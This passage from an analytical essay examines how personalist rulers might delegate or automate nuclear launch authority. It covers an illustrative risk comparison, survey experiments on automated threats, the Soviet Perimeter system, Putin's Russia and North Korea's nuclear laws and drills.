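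This arrangement would suit a ruler who could see a war coming, as Saddam could in January 1991. Like conditional delegation, it would fail if the opening strike killed the ruler before he acted. An enemy that knew about it would also have a reason to attack when there was no crisis.

False alarms become more likely in a crisis too. Conventional bombs cut cables, jamming blocks the ruler's signal, and tired crews make mistakes. A machine that has been off for years may also have faults that nobody has found.

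Somebody also has to be able to switch the machine off. If only the ruler can, and he falls into a coma during a crisis, it will stay on until the crisis is over and perhaps long after. If an aide can too, a plotter or foreign spy needs only to win over that aide before killing the ruler.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to show how a ruler might compare the options; nobody knows the real figures. Each number is the chance, in one year, of a disaster that would end his rule.

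| Who can launch | Enemy attack ends the regime | Insiders misuse the weapons | False launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ruler | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2.15% |
| Officers | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| A machine | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

In the example, personal control carries the highest risk of enemy attack. Delegating to officers or a machine halves that risk, but officers bring a much higher risk of misuse and the machine a much higher risk of a false launch. If the risks stayed the same for 20 years, the ruler's total chance of disaster would be lowest with the machine, at about 30%, compared with 35% under personal control and 41% with officers.

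The machine's advantage over personal control is fragile. It disappears if the chance of a false launch is above 0.85% a year rather than the assumed 0.5%, or if the machine deters enemies less well than the ruler hoped. With an attack risk of 1.5%, the machine's total risk rises to 2.3%.

Simple addition also treats the three disasters as equally bad. A ruler might survive misuse by insiders, perhaps in exile, but he would probably not survive the retaliation for a false launch. If he counts a false launch as twice as bad as each of the others, the machine scores 2.3 and personal control 2.2, so he should keep the codes himself.

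The same method can test the crisis switch. If the machine is on for about five weeks a year, the chance of a false launch falls to roughly 0.1%, but maintenance crews still pose a 0.3% risk all year. If the part-time machine provides half of the full protection against attack, the attack risk is 1.5% and the total is 1.9%, which is still lower than under personal control. If it provides only a quarter, because enemies can strike while it is off, the total is 2.15%, the same as under personal control.

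These results depend on numbers that a ruler would find very hard to estimate. He has some experience of plots and can study what happened to other rulers, but he has almost no evidence about whether the chance of a false launch is 0.5% or 1%, and the engineers who could advise him may be afraid to give the higher figure. A cautious ruler could reasonably prefer the risk of a plot, which he understands better, to the risk of a false launch.

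### Would an enemy be more afraid of a machine?

The machine in the example helps the ruler only by making an attack less likely. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments are the best evidence on whether people take a threat against them more seriously when it is automated.

They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Respondents first read a version of the warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then one in which Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignored him. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically when its sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both cases, British and American intelligence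 confirmed that the order was real, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

Naming nuclear weapons in the threat made a large difference even without automation. In the first study, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The table shows what automation added to an explicit nuclear threat.

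| Respondents | Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to cross Russia's line | Estimated chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
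| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The second and third studies were harder tests because Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences that said whether Putin or a computer would decide. Each member of Parliament read both threats, in random order, which helped compensate for the small sample.

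The respondents thought an automated launch was no more likely than one ordered by Putin, but they were less willing to risk it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated launch, since nobody can reason with a computer, or that they thought voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to a computer. Neither explanation has been tested. If the first is right, a machine could deter an enemy who still thinks it will probably not fire.

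These respondents cannot stand in for dictators, because the experiments asked them only whether to defy somebody else's machine. The experiments did not ask whether they would want one to use against their own enemies if their lives depended on its sensors and a general was waiting to replace them. A member of Parliament who loses an argument about Estonia might lose a seat, but does not face those dangers. The experiments therefore inform only the attack column of the worked example.

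Even that scenario only loosely matches the case of a ruler who fears decapitation. In the scenario, Putin is alive and uses the machine to protect an invasion. A ruler who fears decapitation wants to convince an enemy that killing him will bring retaliation. That threat may already be more believable than Putin's because the enemy would have attacked first, so automation would add less to it. Schwartz and Horowitz leave threats outside a crisis to future research.

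The intelligence reports in the scenario also remove the ruler's hardest problem, proving that the machine exists. Horowitz and colleagues compare an unproved system to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out his steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know he can no longer swerve. Without those reports, the ruler could stage a test or announce the machine in public, but showing an enemy the code might reveal how to defeat it. His generals would also learn from an announcement that he doesn't trust them to avenge him.

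In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that claims to have automated nuclear launch may be more believable from autocracies known to distrust their armed forces. A long record of purges would then make a dictator's threat more credible, because outsiders could see why he would want a machine. But Schwartz and Horowitz also note that he would have a reason to bluff. In the worked example, a ruler who kept personal control but convinced his enemies that he had a machine would face a total risk of 1.15%, well below that of a ruler who built one. Enemies can work this out too, so they may doubt even a ruler who is telling the truth.

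Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, and they call the effects in their experiments meaningful but modest. A gain of that size might be enough for a ruler who is close to defeat, but it is too little for one who expects to be in power for another twenty years.

### What he could do without a machine

A ruler could name a relative to take over the weapons if he died. A son or sister may want revenge when a brigade commander would not, and a person can check whether the ruler is really dead before acting. But the relative might still refuse to retaliate, because they would also inherit the country and retaliation would probably destroy it. Misuse is a greater concern, because the heir gains power when the ruler dies and would already hold the most important weapons. Saddam and Asad both had trouble with relatives they had trusted. The option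 looks better in a family that has already managed one or two successions, as North Korea's has.

In Britain, each new prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. No enemy knows what they say. The prime minister can order restraint as well as retaliation, and the commander who opens the letter can use whatever information he has about the situation.

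The British system works because the government already trusts the crews with the ability to fire, and a dictator would be reluctant to give his crews that ability. If he sent the codes with the letter, only the envelope would stop an officer from using them early, but if he kept them, the letter would be useless after his death. He could give half of each code to two officers who dislike each other. This would make misuse harder but roughly double the chance of refusal, since either officer could prevent a launch. Sealed orders would suit a ruler who was fairly confident of his officers and mainly worried about being unreachable.

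Of the human options, a special guard unit is the least likely to refuse a launch order, provided that its members, like Iraq's secret police, don't expect to survive the fall of the regime. But it could turn on the ruler, as Saddam feared his Republican Guard might. A small unit without tanks, based away from the capital, would be less able to stage a coup, although it could still use the nuclear weapons to bargain.

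The guard might also be too willing to fire. Men who believe they will die anyway have little reason to spend an extra hour checking whether the ruler is alive. They might therefore fire as readily as the machine, although someone could still reach them by telephone.

More survivable missiles would reduce the pressure to decide quickly. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger retaliatory forces partly because such forces would make automation less tempting. If an enemy can't destroy the missiles, whoever takes power after the ruler's death has days or weeks to find the codes or get past the locks and then retaliate. The enemy can't be sure the new leader will make peace. False alarms are also less dangerous, because nobody has to fire before the facts are clear.

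Even if missiles survive an attack that kills the ruler, nobody has to use them in revenge, and a successor with a month to think may well decide against it. The missiles are also expensive, and dispersing them leaves them with crews whom the ruler can't easily watch. The best-protected weapons are therefore the hardest to keep under personal control, which is a problem for a ruler who fears misuse above all. Submarines are the extreme case, since a crew at sea may be out of contact for long periods.

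The ruler could combine several of these methods. In the most promising combination, a machine would hold the codes while he was alive, so that officers couldn't misuse them. After an attack that cut him off, it would release the codes to a small guard unit, whose members would decide whether to fire. A false alarm would then temporarily give the unit codes it shouldn't have, but wouldn't cause a launch as long as its members noticed the mistake.

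Guards who receive launch codes from a machine might not notice if it has made a mistake. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The crews had the final say over firing, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar, and army investigators found a culture of trusting the system without question. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. If a machine built to send codes only after the ruler's death sent them to a guard unit in a bunker, the guards, chosen for obedience, would be under great pressure to assume that the machine was right.

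## What does the Soviet automatic retaliation system show?

The Soviet Union built a system close to this last combination, in which machines pass launch authority to a small crew after an attack. The system, named Perimeter and often called Dead Hand, went on combat duty in 1985, according to an essay in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped to perfect it. Perimeter is the obvious precedent for a dictator who wants a machine to retaliate if he is killed, but a party leadership and a general staff built it, and only after years of trying to make sure that nobody could launch without Moscow.

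### Soviet control before Perimeter

Soviet leaders seem at first to have relied on physical custody of warheads to prevent unauthorized use. According to Western sources cited by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the KGB, the Soviet security police, stored and transported nuclear warheads until the late 1960s and kept them apart from missiles and aircraft. An informant quoted in a CIA (1963) report described KGB guards escorting warheads to military units in special railway cars. An officer who wanted to misuse a missile would first have had to get a warhead from the KGB.

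The evidence for this is thin. The CIA's informant was unsure what one of the generals he named did, and according to a Soviet account of the 1962 deployment to Cuba, the 12th Main Directorate, a defence ministry body, prepared the warheads. FAS's *12th Main Directorate* traces the directorate to the atomic project of the 1940s, and it still looks after Russia's warheads. Perhaps the KGB supplied the guards and the directorate supplied the technicians.

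A ruler who trusts the secret police risks being overthrown with their help. In October 1964, the head of the KGB helped other party leaders remove Nikita Khrushchev. They didn't need nuclear weapons to do it, and Khrushchev's authority over the arsenal didn't protect him.

Two years earlier, Khrushchev had faced the delegation problem himself. He sent Cuba about 160 nuclear warheads, nearly 100 of them for short-range weapons that could destroy an American landing force. In September 1962, the defence ministry drafted an order that would have let the Soviet commander there, General Issa Pliyev, use the short-range weapons if the Americans invaded and he could not reach Moscow. The defence minister never signed it. Anatoly Gribkov, a general who helped plan the operation, later said that Khrushchev had already given Pliyev this permission orally, but historians dispute that.

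Moscow tightened control once the crisis began. On 22 October, it told Pliyev to prepare to fight without his nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it forbade him to use any of them without its orders. Khrushchev did the opposite of conditional delegation, in which a leader loosens control as war approaches, even though an invasion looked likely and the US Navy had surrounded the island his commander was on. The warheads probably had no locks that Moscow could operate remotely, so the ban depended on Pliyev's obedience and on how far the storage sites were from the launchers.

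Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, said that the staff set out in the early 1970s to rule out unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and was confident of its central control by the middle of the decade. General Andrian Danilevich, a strategist on the General Staff, said that the staff then turned to making sure that an order to retaliate would get through.

Aleksei Kalashnikov, a missile tester who chaired a technical committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after an all-out attack. The missile industry's research institute put the figure at 6%, and the Rocket Forces' own institute put it at 10%. Only one military cable linked Moscow to the Far East.

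### How Perimeter works

Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from Yarynich; Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who wrote about it in 1993; and the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter that draws heavily on Blair and Yarynich, explains how the system fits into the rest of Soviet and Russian command. Together these accounts describe five steps.

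1. **A leader switches it on.** The system is off in normal times. In a crisis, the supreme commander gives permission in advance for a retaliatory strike without a further order from him, probably at the same time as he puts the nuclear forces on full alert.
2. **Sensors check for nuclear explosions on home territory.** They measure shocks in the ground, radiation and air pressure, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.
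3. **The equipment tests its links to the leadership.** If anybody in the defence ministry answers, the process stops there.
4. **Authority passes to a crew in a bunker.** Hoffman, in a passage quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, places duty officers in hardened concrete globes deep underground.
5. **The crew launches command rockets.** These carry radio transmitters, and for 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast launch orders and authorising codes to the missile fields below.

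Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews. Submarines and bombers can probably also receive the signal, but their crews would still have to act on it.

The fifth step is the most attractive to a ruler who doubts his officers, because an ordinary order to retaliate works only if launch crews across the country obey it. With Perimeter, launching the silo missiles depends on a few people in one bunker. They could still refuse, and nobody has published a reliable account of how the Soviet Union chose them. In an interview broadcast by KPBS (2009), the speaker describes the person who receives the authority as "some junior official". That might suit a ruler guarding against coups, since a junior officer is an unlikely rival, but it would also leave the launch decision to someone with little experience of judging whether an attack was real.

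### How much does a person decide?

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the bunker crew has any choice. Researchers working for the Pentagon interviewed several of them in the early 1990s, and *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the results. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) later published the study and summarised the dispute in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

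| Who | Role | What happens once a leader has switched the system on and an attack has cut off Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Valery Yarynich | Colonel who worked on Perimeter | A crew must still act |
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces | The rockets launch by themselves |
| Vitalii Kataev | Former adviser on arms to the party's Central Committee | The rockets launch by themselves |
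| Viktor Surikov | Missile institute deputy director who helped to design an automatic trigger | No automatic launch, because the trigger never entered service |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff strategist | No automatic launch, because development stopped |

Korobushin gave the most emphatic account. In *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*, the interview volume of the same study, he describes a system that would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button, even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said that the system was not on and that somebody would activate it only in a crisis.

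The two men who described an automatic launch are not independent witnesses. Kataev sat in on Korobushin's December 1992 interview, held in Kataev's office, and gave his own account of the trigger six months later. The researchers tried to question people separately but sometimes had to include the colleagues who had arranged the meeting.

Surikov is more convincing. A designer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own work, and Danilevich, who had no stake in the design, also said that the Soviet side had abandoned the idea. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reaches the same conclusion from other sources. Korobushin may have been describing the plan and not the finished system. Or he may have meant only that no leader in Moscow had to push a button, which would also be true if a crew pushed it. The researchers wrote up his and Surikov's accounts from notes,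 so the exact words are uncertain.

Loose descriptions have sustained the belief that Dead Hand is fully automatic. RAND, the American research organisation, lists a false alarm in Dead Hand as one of three routes to accidental nuclear war and describes the system as an automated one that can launch without orders from national leaders. That could mean the machine launches by itself or that a crew in a bunker makes the final decision.

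### The automatic trigger that Akhromeev rejected

Surikov said that he and his staff designed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. It would have launched the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. The head of his institute and Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry, both approved the design. Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who later told the Americans that the trigger existed.

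*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a plan that relied on a timer. A leader who received the first signs of an attack could activate Perimeter, and if no order to stop arrived within a set period, the command rockets would launch. The plan was attractive because a leader could cancel the strike if the warning proved false. The planners gave it up because they feared that the stop order might not work. Burr and Savranskaya report that Danilevich gave a similar reason, calling automatic systems "too dangerous and unreliable".

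The dates in Surikov's story don't quite fit. Baklanov became party secretary for military industry only in 1988, the last year Akhromeev headed the General Staff. Surikov may have used a title Baklanov only received later. If the title was right, designers were still proposing an automatic trigger three years after Perimeter went on duty. Akhromeev died in 1991, before Surikov told his story, so nobody could check it with him.

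According to Surikov, the weapons designers and a party official wanted an automatic trigger, and professional soldiers stopped it. The soldiers were probably right about the danger, but they also had a stake in the outcome, because an automatic trigger would have taken the last decision away from officers. A ruler who already distrusts his generals could conclude from the same advice that they wanted to keep the power to disobey him.

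### A reason not to launch early

Yarynich and another Russian expert, Zheleznyakov, argued that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders more than to frighten Americans. They said, as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that guaranteed retaliation would calm anyone in Moscow who wanted to fire at the first alarm.

Moscow might have wanted this because its leaders would have had so little time to respond to an attack. According to Korobushin, satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before they landed, but the Soviet side didn't treat an attack as confirmed until radar picked up the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact. If the leaders then took 10 minutes to decide, the order took 13 seconds to send and the missiles needed a minute to get ready, the force would launch with less than 3 minutes to spare. A leader who believes his missiles will be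 useless if he waits has a strong reason to act on a doubtful warning. With Perimeter, he can switch the system on and wait. If the warning is false, no bombs explode, so the crew never receives launch authority.

This is the best argument for a semi-automatic system, and it applies to any leader with a short warning time. It also explains why the Soviet Union built Perimeter but kept it secret, which makes little sense if the purpose was to deter Washington. But the argument comes from people with a reason to present the system favorably, especially Yarynich, who had worked on it.

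Perimeter did not end the pressure to decide quickly. In January 1995, ten years after the system entered service, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible attack. The alert activated the nuclear briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, they followed the rocket on their terminals for about eight minutes, which left perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision.

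A personalist ruler may also care less about Perimeter's guarantee that the enemy will suffer after the leader is dead. That guarantee could reassure a party leadership or a general staff that wants the state's threats to hold no matter who is in charge. But a ruler who mainly wants to stay alive gains nothing from it unless it deters the attack.

### Why it would be hard to copy

The Soviet Union had an unusual need for a system that did not depend on one man. Burr and Savranskaya recount that Leonid Brezhnev had a massive stroke in January 1976 and took little part in government afterwards. When a Soviet leader died or fell ill, the Politburo carried on and eventually chose another. Its members could accept a command system that worked without the general secretary because the political system already did. A personalist ruler has usually made sure that his government can't work without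 him.

Akhromeev could veto a project that a party secretary had approved because the General Staff had the last word on how the weapons would operate. In a regime where the ruler picks generals for loyalty, probably no one would tell him that an automatic retaliation system was too dangerous.

The size of a country and its arsenal also affects how well such a system works. The Soviet Union covered 22 million square kilometres, so engineers could place sensors thousands of kilometres apart, and a single accident was unlikely to look like a nationwide attack. In a small country, one explosion might reach every sensor. Russia still has about 5,459 warheads, including those awaiting dismantlement, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025). If some missiles fail to receive Perimeter's signal, plenty of others may launch, a margin that a ruler with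 thirty missiles lacks.

A personalist ruler without silos also loses most of the benefit of bypassing the launch crews, because a missile on a truck needs a crew to drive it out and raise it, and that crew can refuse. Perimeter's sensors would miss a conventional decapitation strike of the kind South Korea has planned.

During the Moscow coup of August 1991, plotters confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and cut his telephones, including his link to the nuclear command system. They ran no risk of triggering Perimeter, because it required nuclear explosions as well as lost contact, and a leader had to have switched it on. One plotter, Baklanov, had approved the automatic trigger, by Surikov's account. Another, the defence minister, had his own nuclear briefcase.

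### Perimeter under Putin

Many scholars now class Vladimir Putin's Russia as a personalist regime, but Putin inherited Perimeter, and his keeping it is weak evidence of whether he would have built it. Keeping a system that engineers have already built and tested, and that his enemies already believe in, involves far less cost and risk than ordering a new one. Scrapping it might also look like weakness.

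Russian officials say very little about Perimeter. In 2011, Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that it existed and was on combat duty. In 2018, Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had been the Rocket Forces' chief of staff, said it was working and that Russia had improved it, but he didn't explain how. He also worried that few missiles might be left for it to launch after an American first strike. In July 2025, during an online quarrel with President Trump, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev reminded him how dangerous the Dead Hand could be, while joking that it did not exist. Trump announced the next day that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

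These remarks reveal little about the system's condition. Warrior Maven still describes the command rockets as modified SS-17 missiles, a type Russia retired in the 1990s, so a working Perimeter must use something newer. Outsiders don't know how many command rockets are on duty, whether all the old sensors still work, or who serves in the bunkers. An official who calls the system "improved" may mean new radios or a new role for computers.

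Russia's published nuclear policy gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The 2020 policy and its 2024 replacement both allow a nuclear response to an attack on vital state or military sites if the damage would prevent Russian nuclear forces from retaliating. This covers part of the gap left by Perimeter's sensors, since a conventional strike on the command system could meet that condition, but a person would have to judge whether it had.

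Putin also inherited a check on his own power. As *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains, the command system allows a launch order only after the early-warning system has reported a missile attack. For a first strike, someone at the central command post has to create that signal by hand, on orders from both the supreme commander and the defence minister. The arrangement was meant to stop a leader from starting a nuclear war alone. How well it would work now depends on whether a defence minister would refuse Putin, who appoints the minister and can dismiss him. In May 2024, he replaced Sergei Shoigu with Andrei Belousov, an economist with no military career.

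### The Wagner mutiny

On 23 June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary company, led an armed revolt against Russia's military leaders. His men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov without a serious fight, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow before he called off the revolt the next day. Rulers trying to prevent coups often encourage a second army like Wagner, but Wagner, like Rifaat al-Asad's brigades, became a threat itself.

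Some of his fighters turned off towards Voronezh-45, one of the central storage sites where the 12th Main Directorate keeps warheads. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said they reached the site and wanted to seize small Soviet-era nuclear devices, but could not get through the doors. The US government said it could not confirm this and had seen no sign that nuclear weapons were at risk. Budanov had strong reason to make Russia look unstable, and it is doubtful that any such devices still work.

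The mutiny is weak evidence about how Russian custody of nuclear weapons would hold up in a longer revolt, or one that the guards supported. If Budanov was right, the vault kept out a few men for a few hours, and if he was wrong, nobody tested it. The mutiny does fit the view that a nuclear weapon is of little use to plotters in a hurry, because Prigozhin had no means of firing a warhead and got further with tanks and a confused army than he could have with one.

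Wagner's armed revolt apparently did not change Putin's nuclear arrangements. He dismantled Wagner as an independent force, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the revolt. But there is no public evidence that Putin took warheads away from the 12th Main Directorate, gave them to his bodyguards or made Perimeter more automatic. One might have expected him to want automatic retaliation more after his army stood aside. He may have made changes in secret, or concluded that his nuclear guards had stayed loyal.

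Putin has backed a nuclear weapon that carries no crew, but he has also spent heavily on protecting the people who give the orders. The weapon, Poseidon, is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, and he announced a successful test in October 2025. It has no sailors aboard who might refuse or turn back, but somebody still has to launch it. In November 2020, he told his generals that Russia had almost finished a new, highly protected command post for its nuclear forces, and that its equipment was as simple and reliable as a Kalashnikov rifle.

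## Has North Korea delegated launch, and to whom or what?

North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. The same law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system, so some analysts compare it with Perimeter. A newer constitutional clause lets Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to an organisation whose members he appoints. The best explanation of these texts, and of North Korea's drills since, is that Kim has planned for people to retaliate without a fresh order from him. There is no public evidence of a machine that would do it for them, and outsiders don't know whether he has given anyone the means to launch.

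### What the laws provide

North Korea's first nuclear law, of 1 April 2013, reserved the final decision to launch for the army's supreme commander, a post Kim held. On 8 September 2022, the Supreme People's Assembly, the country's rubber-stamp parliament, replaced it with a longer law (official text in KCNA's *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated*, 2022). The nuclear weapons analyst Ankit Panda calls the 2022 law the most detailed official statement on how North Korea commands its nuclear forces in NK News' *North Korea’s new nuclear law drives nail in the coffin of denuclearization*. North Korea has since added another provision to its constitution.

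| Text | Who commands | If an attack endangers the command system | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 law | Kim, as supreme commander of the army | No provision | No special body |
| 2022 law | Kim, as head of the State Affairs Commission, the top state policy body | An automatic and immediate strike under a plan decided in advance | A nuclear command organisation, which Kim appoints, assists him from decision to execution |
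| Constitution, as amended by March 2026 | Kim, in the same post | No provision in the article on command | Kim may delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the command organisation |

Kim held both posts in 2022, so the change of title did not change who gives the order. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean research institute, takes the change as a sign that political considerations now count alongside military ones. Smith and Bernstein had just finished studying Kim's options, in *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (2022), when the law appeared. Their article *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), for the North Korea analysis website 38 North, suggests that the new title may reflect Kim's relations with his generals. Neither reading has much support, because the constitution also makes the head of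 the State Affairs Commission supreme commander.

The clause on the automatic strike is harder to interpret, even in Korean. Seo (2023), in *북한의 새로운 핵태세 전환과 한국의 대응 전략*, a study of the North's nuclear posture, calls the strike *jadongjeok*, the ordinary Korean word for "automatic". Like the English word, it can mean that a machine acts by itself or that something follows without a fresh decision, as with an automatic pay rise. Seo's word for carrying out the strike, *danhaeng*, usually refers to people acting on a bold decision, such as a purge or a raid, which slightly favours the reading that people would carry it out. But the clause doesn't identify anyone who would launch the weapons.

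The condition for the strike is also vague. An attack only has to put the command system "in danger", so Kim could still be alive. Bombing a communications bunker would presumably qualify, and heavy jamming might. A coup or a stroke would not, because the danger has to come from an attack by hostile forces. A machine can detect a lost signal or a nuclear explosion, but it can't easily determine whether the command system is in danger or who is responsible.

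The law separately lists five situations in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons. One is an actual or imminent attack on the nuclear command body, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. Judging whether an attack is imminent also seems to be a job for a person.

### The power to delegate

South Korea's Ministry of Unification released North Korea's revised constitution in May 2026. North Korea posted it on Naenara, its official web portal, in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Until then, the constitution had been offline since March 2024, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026).

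The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) compares the old and new articles on military command. The 2023 article put Kim in charge of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons. The new one, Article 89, adds that he commands the nuclear forces and may delegate the authority to use them to the command organisation. Elsewhere the institute writes that he "should" delegate, but its table has "may", as does Sputnik's *朝鮮首次公佈新憲法，承認存在朝韓兩個國家* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency based on the text on Naenara. The difference matters because "may" allows Kim never to delegate.

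Article 89 sets no conditions for delegating and does not limit the organisation to retaliation. It also leaves open whether the delegated authority would lapse if Kim died, when it would be needed most.

The "automatic" retaliation clause was already in the 2022 law, as Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* recorded at the time, and the new element is the power to delegate. Some news reports in 2026 gave the impression that the constitution itself now orders automatic retaliation. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* presented the clause as a revision, and Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* relayed a South Korean intelligence briefing in similar terms.

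Analysts disagree about how much the new clause changes. The Institute for the Study of War says it is North Korea's first mention of delegation in connection with nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it very probably just publicises existing plans for a war or a decapitation strike, because the 2022 law already implied that launch authority could pass to others. The answer depends on what "automatically" meant in the 2022 law. If it meant that officers would act on orders they already had, Kim had delegated by then, but if it meant that a machine would launch the weapons, delegating to people is new.

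### Five ways to launch without Kim

Before the 2022 law appeared, Smith and Bernstein had worked out five ways in which Kim could arrange for others to use his weapons:

- **Automatic:** Kim alone decides, but he has an order recorded in advance that goes to his commanders if he fears an attack is about to remove him.
- **Devolution:** a named successor takes over command.
- **Delegation:** Kim orders the use of nuclear weapons, then leaves some of the details to his commanders.
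- **Pre-delegation:** commanders may launch if they lose contact with Kim or he is incapacitated.
- **Hybrid:** selected units with short-range weapons receive some of this authority, while Kim keeps control of the long-range missiles.

Smith and Bernstein thought the law came closest to the automatic model. Despite its name, that model doesn't have a machine make the decision. They compared it to a button on Kim's desk, and noted that under the law, members of the command organisation help him from decision to execution. In their view, survivors are meant to carry out a fixed plan without reconsidering it.

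This arrangement would preserve Kim's authority, but if he has to send the recorded order himself, an attack that kills him without warning would also prevent retaliation. If his commanders already have the order, they need some way of knowing when to obey it, which makes the automatic model start to resemble pre-delegation.

Smith and Bernstein found nothing in the law to suggest that launch authority would pass to a successor if Kim died. Panda suggested that a senior official might have the task of authorising strikes in that case, in a September 2022 Reuters report carried by The Business Standard as *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. The constitution now allows Kim to give launch authority to an organisation, which lends some support to Panda's view.

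Kim may have intended the two provisions for different situations. If he sees a war coming, as Saddam Hussein did in January 1991, he can use Article 89 to delegate. If the enemy attacks before he has delegated, the 2022 clause still calls for a strike under the existing plan. Somebody would have to decide that the clause applied, most likely the members of the command organisation.

North Korea has not published a list of those members. APLN's informed guess is that they include military commanders and people from the State Affairs Commission and the party's leading bodies, and that a planning department staffed mainly by officers might send the release codes to launch units. If this is right, officers handle the codes but answer to a committee Kim appoints.

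A committee is useful to Kim only if some of its members survive him, so they would need a separate command centre away from him. Smith and Bernstein make the same point about anyone next in line. North Korea has not announced such a centre, though it would have good reason to keep one secret.

### The "nuclear trigger" drills

If Kim has arranged for officers to act on orders given in advance, we would expect North Korea to train crews to receive a launch order, check that it is genuine and prepare their weapons. It has done so publicly since the autumn of 2022, when state media reported two weeks of exercises by what they called tactical nuclear operation units. In one exercise, soldiers practised taking warheads out of storage, moving them and handling them quickly and safely.

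The drills became more elaborate in March 2023. According to Seo, a short-range missile with a dummy warhead exploded 800 metres above its target on 19 March, and cruise missiles exploded 600 metres above theirs three days later. North Korea also tested Haeil, an underwater drone that it claims can carry a nuclear weapon. At the end of the month, Kim inspected an integrated system for managing nuclear weapons that state media called Haekbangasoe, or "nuclear trigger".

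In April 2024, North Korean rocket artillery crews took part for the first time in a drill of the country's "nuclear trigger" system. According to state media, the authorities issued the "Volcano Alert", the country's highest nuclear alert. A unit then switched to a counterattack posture, received its orders and fired four rockets at an island 352 km away. The reports describe people passing orders from the top of the chain of command to the crews, although the system's name suggests a device that fires weapons.

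Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, thinks the exercises demonstrate advanced proficiency in nuclear command and in authenticating orders. That may be too generous, because state media choose what to report, and a drill in which everyone knows when the order will come is much easier than a war in which communications have failed. Still, repeated practice makes soldiers more likely to be able to carry out the procedure.

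The drills are better evidence of a working chain of command than of delegation. Kim supervised several of them, and state media have not described one in which he was absent and somebody else gave the order. They probably wouldn't describe such a drill, though, because rehearsing for Kim's death would require senior officials to practise commanding nuclear weapons without him, and few of them would want to appear eager to do so.

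### Who holds the warheads?

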